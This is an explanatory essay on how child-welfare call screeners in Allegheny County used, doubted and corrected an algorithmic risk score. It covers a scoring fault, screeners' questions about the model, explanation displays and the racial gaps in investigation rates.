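For most of the tool's first year and a half, a fault made some database queries return zero even when a family had a record, so the tool calculated some scores from incomplete histories. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what each score should have been. They then compared reports whose displayed scores were similar but whose correct scores differed. Screeners who simply followed the tool would have investigated these reports at the same rate.

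At the time, a high enough score for removal triggered a "mandatory" investigation, though a supervisor could still waive it.

| What the screen showed | Correct score | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory investigation | All such reports | 66% |
| Mandatory investigation | Too low to trigger it | 57% |
| 11 to 15 | Higher than shown | Almost 60% |
| 11 to 15 | Same as shown, or lower | About 30% |

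Screeners were good at recognizing families whose scores were too low, and investigated them about twice as often as other families with similar displayed scores. Even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low, screeners were as likely to investigate as when the screen called for a mandatory investigation.

Screeners were not as good at resisting scores that were too high. They followed 57% of the false mandatory alerts, and below the top of the scale they treated overestimated scores much like correct ones. Some of the resulting investigations may have been sensible anyway, because a caller can describe something alarming about a family with a modest score.

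The investigators' findings support the screeners' judgment. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed scores were too low and for 15% of the others.

However, the study does not show that anyone noticed a particular score was wrong. Screeners who ignored the tool and judged each report from the call and the records would have produced much the same pattern. But they did not ignore it completely. For reports whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation, the investigation rate rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after it, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%. The score seems most likely to have influenced screeners without replacing their own reading of the case. Most of the errors were also small, so the study is weaker evidence of how staff would cope with a tool that was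 badly wrong most of the time.

### Why they could resist

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the most important reason was that screeners could open the county's records themselves. If the tool wrongly counted no earlier reports about a family, screeners could still find those reports in the file. They also had the caller's account and the authority to disagree with the tool. Many had learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read a file without it. These explanations come from the researchers' discussions with staff, and the data cannot show how much each one mattered.

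The last of these advantages fades as staff leave. In 2022, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that less experienced screeners' decisions matched the scores more closely than did the decisions of senior colleagues who had worked without the tool. Four of the nine screeners in Kawakami and colleagues' study had never done the job without the tool.

The tool gave no explanation of its scores, and it is unclear whether one would have helped. A list of the facts behind a score might have exposed the fault, since a screener would have seen "no earlier reports" and known it was false. But the list might have looked complete enough that screeners stopped opening the file. That is a real concern because people in the apartment-price experiment corrected odd predictions less often when they could see the formula.

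### What screeners wanted to know

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37 hours at the hotline office in 2021, watching and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. After years with the tool, most knew very little about how it worked. One asked the interviewer to explain which facts the tool used.

Like some of the Pennsylvania judges who asked for "the math", many of the staff wanted to know the factors and their weights. They also had questions that a table of weights would not answer, such as which members of the household had raised the score and by how much. One wondered whether a dead relative could count. Another suggested an explanation much shorter than the full method: "these are the top three things influencing the score".

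In the meantime, the screeners guessed scores before running the tool, and sometimes ran it with and without a particular relative to see what changed. In effect, they were making their own counterfactual explanations. Judges ignored the counterfactual explanations they were given, but the screeners chose what to test, usually a fact they already doubted. In one case, a high score seemed to come mainly from including a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child.

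They correctly believed that earlier reports raised the score. They also thought that more people in a household always raised it, but in the published model a larger number of children lowers it. One screener said the allegations had no effect on the score, then saw a score go up after adding new allegations. A supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the facts. Experiences like these made some staff distrust the tool.

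Keeping the weights secret did not fully prevent gaming either. One participant, who believed that the type of allegation mattered, avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when the allegations might raise the score unfairly. Screeners can still adjust the inputs by guessing at the weights, and may adjust them badly if they guess wrong.

The staff found mid-range scores hardest to use and generally disregarded them. Wildeman and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found the same in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado, which uses a similar tool. Caseworkers there paid attention to very high and very low scores. When they disagreed with a score, they said the tool relied too much on history and did not account for context. They rarely changed a decision to match the score, but voiced no objection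 in principle to using an algorithm.

A better explanation of the score would not have settled every disagreement. Screeners mostly asked whether a child was safe now, while the score predicted removal over two years. One pointed out that the agency's own involvement makes removal more likely, since only the agency can remove a child. Some staff also followed high scores because managers tracked their overrides. One screener had said the score never changed a recommendation, but then switched to recommending an investigation while a researcher watched. The screener explained, "I have to recommend it", although the score was too low to make an investigation mandatory.

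### Sibyl: building the explanations

In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) designed explanations with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a similar score. The county's model used 461 facts. Staff there decide in teams and spend five to ten minutes on each report, much of it weighing what makes a child more or less safe.

The researchers built five displays and tested them with 12 non-experts and 13 child welfare staff. They judged the most useful information to be each fact's contribution to the score, which fits the way the teams already talk about risk and protective factors. In a model that adds up weighted facts, a common way to calculate the contribution is

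contribution = weight × (this family's value − the average value).

Suppose each earlier report has a weight of 0.3 and the average family has two. A family with six earlier reports gets 0.3 × (6 − 2) = 1.2, which raises its predicted risk. If a fault like Allegheny's recorded zero, the contribution would be 0.3 × (0 − 2) = −0.6. The display would show this family's history lowering the risk, and a screener who had just read the file could see that something was wrong. (The weight and the counts are invented.)

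Zytek and colleagues found that explanations could also create cognitive biases. Judging from the formula, one possible source of confusion is that the absence of a problem can appear as a factor. For example, having no earlier reports makes a negative contribution to a family's score.

Such a display would not fix every usability problem they list. They propose explaining individual predictions when staff distrust a score or cannot reconcile it with their own judgment. When a score predicts something irrelevant to the decision, they propose retraining the model on a different outcome. On that reasoning, even an excellent list of factors would not satisfy a screener who thinks removal within two years is the wrong outcome to predict.

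### Racial disparities with and without the screeners

A tool that relies on past contact with public agencies can carry past inequalities into new decisions. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared what screeners did with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child who scored 15 or more and no others.

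| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |

The investigation rates with the tool are well above the 45% that De-Arteaga and colleagues found, perhaps because the studies counted cases differently. The gaps are therefore more informative than the rates themselves. A cut-off of 15 also produced one of the largest gaps of all the cut-offs the team tried. But screeners reduced the disparity at every cut-off, and the team reached the same conclusion in a later re-analysis.

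Screeners did this mainly by judging whether a recorded fact still mattered. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (GroupLens, 2022) describes a screener who set aside a prison term from ten years earlier because it "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The tool predicted the outcomes it was trained on better than the screeners did, though Cheng and colleagues note that screeners were trying to achieve something else.

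Rittenhouse and colleagues instead examined whether screeners with the tool treated families more equally than screeners without it. They found that the tool narrowed the racial gap in investigations by 3.3 percentage points, from 10.9 to 7.6. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' result. Decisions based on the tool alone would have been more unequal than the screeners' decisions, but screeners using the tool made somewhat more equal decisions than screeners had before.

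Most of the improvement came from reports with scores of 18 to 20, where the gap fell by 6 points, or about 65%. Screeners had previously investigated high-scoring white families less often than Black families with similar scores, and the default now applied to both. The overall gap widened again in later years, but the improvement among high-scoring reports lasted. This suggests that the default mattered more than the score itself. In Kentucky, a recommendation had widened the racial gap because judges in some counties followed it less than judges in others. Allegheny's screeners all work in one central office, which may have helped prevent a similar effect.

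Both kinds of error also fell. The share of reports that the county did not investigate but that led to foster care within six months fell from 1.5% to 1.2% for white families and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black families. Investigations that confirmed no allegation became less common. Two of the three authors helped develop the tool. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but a general trend does not explain the improvement, because unconfirmed investigations became more common among abuse reports, which the county must investigate whatever the score.

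### A screener's position and a judge's

A screener can check a score against the facts more easily than most judges can, because the caller is on the phone and most of the data behind the score is in records the screener can open. A Kentucky judge setting bail by phone had a short description from an officer. In a courtroom, though, a judge can question the defendant, and a defence lawyer can dispute a wrong entry. Nobody speaks for the family when a screener runs the tool, so a mistake the screener misses may lead an investigator to visit them.

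Call screeners and bail judges both get poor feedback on their decisions, though a bail judge at least learns when someone misses court. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that screeners were not told what happened to families after a decision, whether or not the county investigated. Screeners can also face informal pressure to send fewer cases for investigation, whereas fear of headlines pushes judges toward caution. One supervisor, for example, heard caseworkers complain about investigations that seemed unnecessary.

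Allegheny County could provide better feedback, because it keeps the scores, the decisions and the later records. In 2024 it planned to give screeners tailored guidance on when their overrides improved or weakened decisions. This might help more than explaining the formula. A screener who learned that overrides based on a parent's old convictions usually turned out well, while those based on a tidy house did not, would know something useful that no list of weights contains. (The example is invented.)

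### The tool in 2025 and 2026

The county's website still presented the tool as in use in 2026. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". That is looser than the county's technical definition, which is the likelihood of removal from home. A child can suffer harm without being removed, and a screener who reads the score as a measure of immediate danger could easily misjudge a case.

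The 2024 plans also included a training module on the science behind the tool, and a new display that might show separate scores for several outcomes. Separate scores would address more directly than a list of factors the screeners' complaint about what the tool predicts.

The strongest evidence that such scores can help children comes from a randomized trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado. According to *Better Together?* (2025), the team heard the full account of the call, looked up each child's score, and then talked until everyone agreed. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that access to the score reduced hospital admissions for child injuries. The pattern of results suggested that the score let the teams concentrate on other important details of the allegations. Like the Dane County trial, this one did not test ways of explaining the score.
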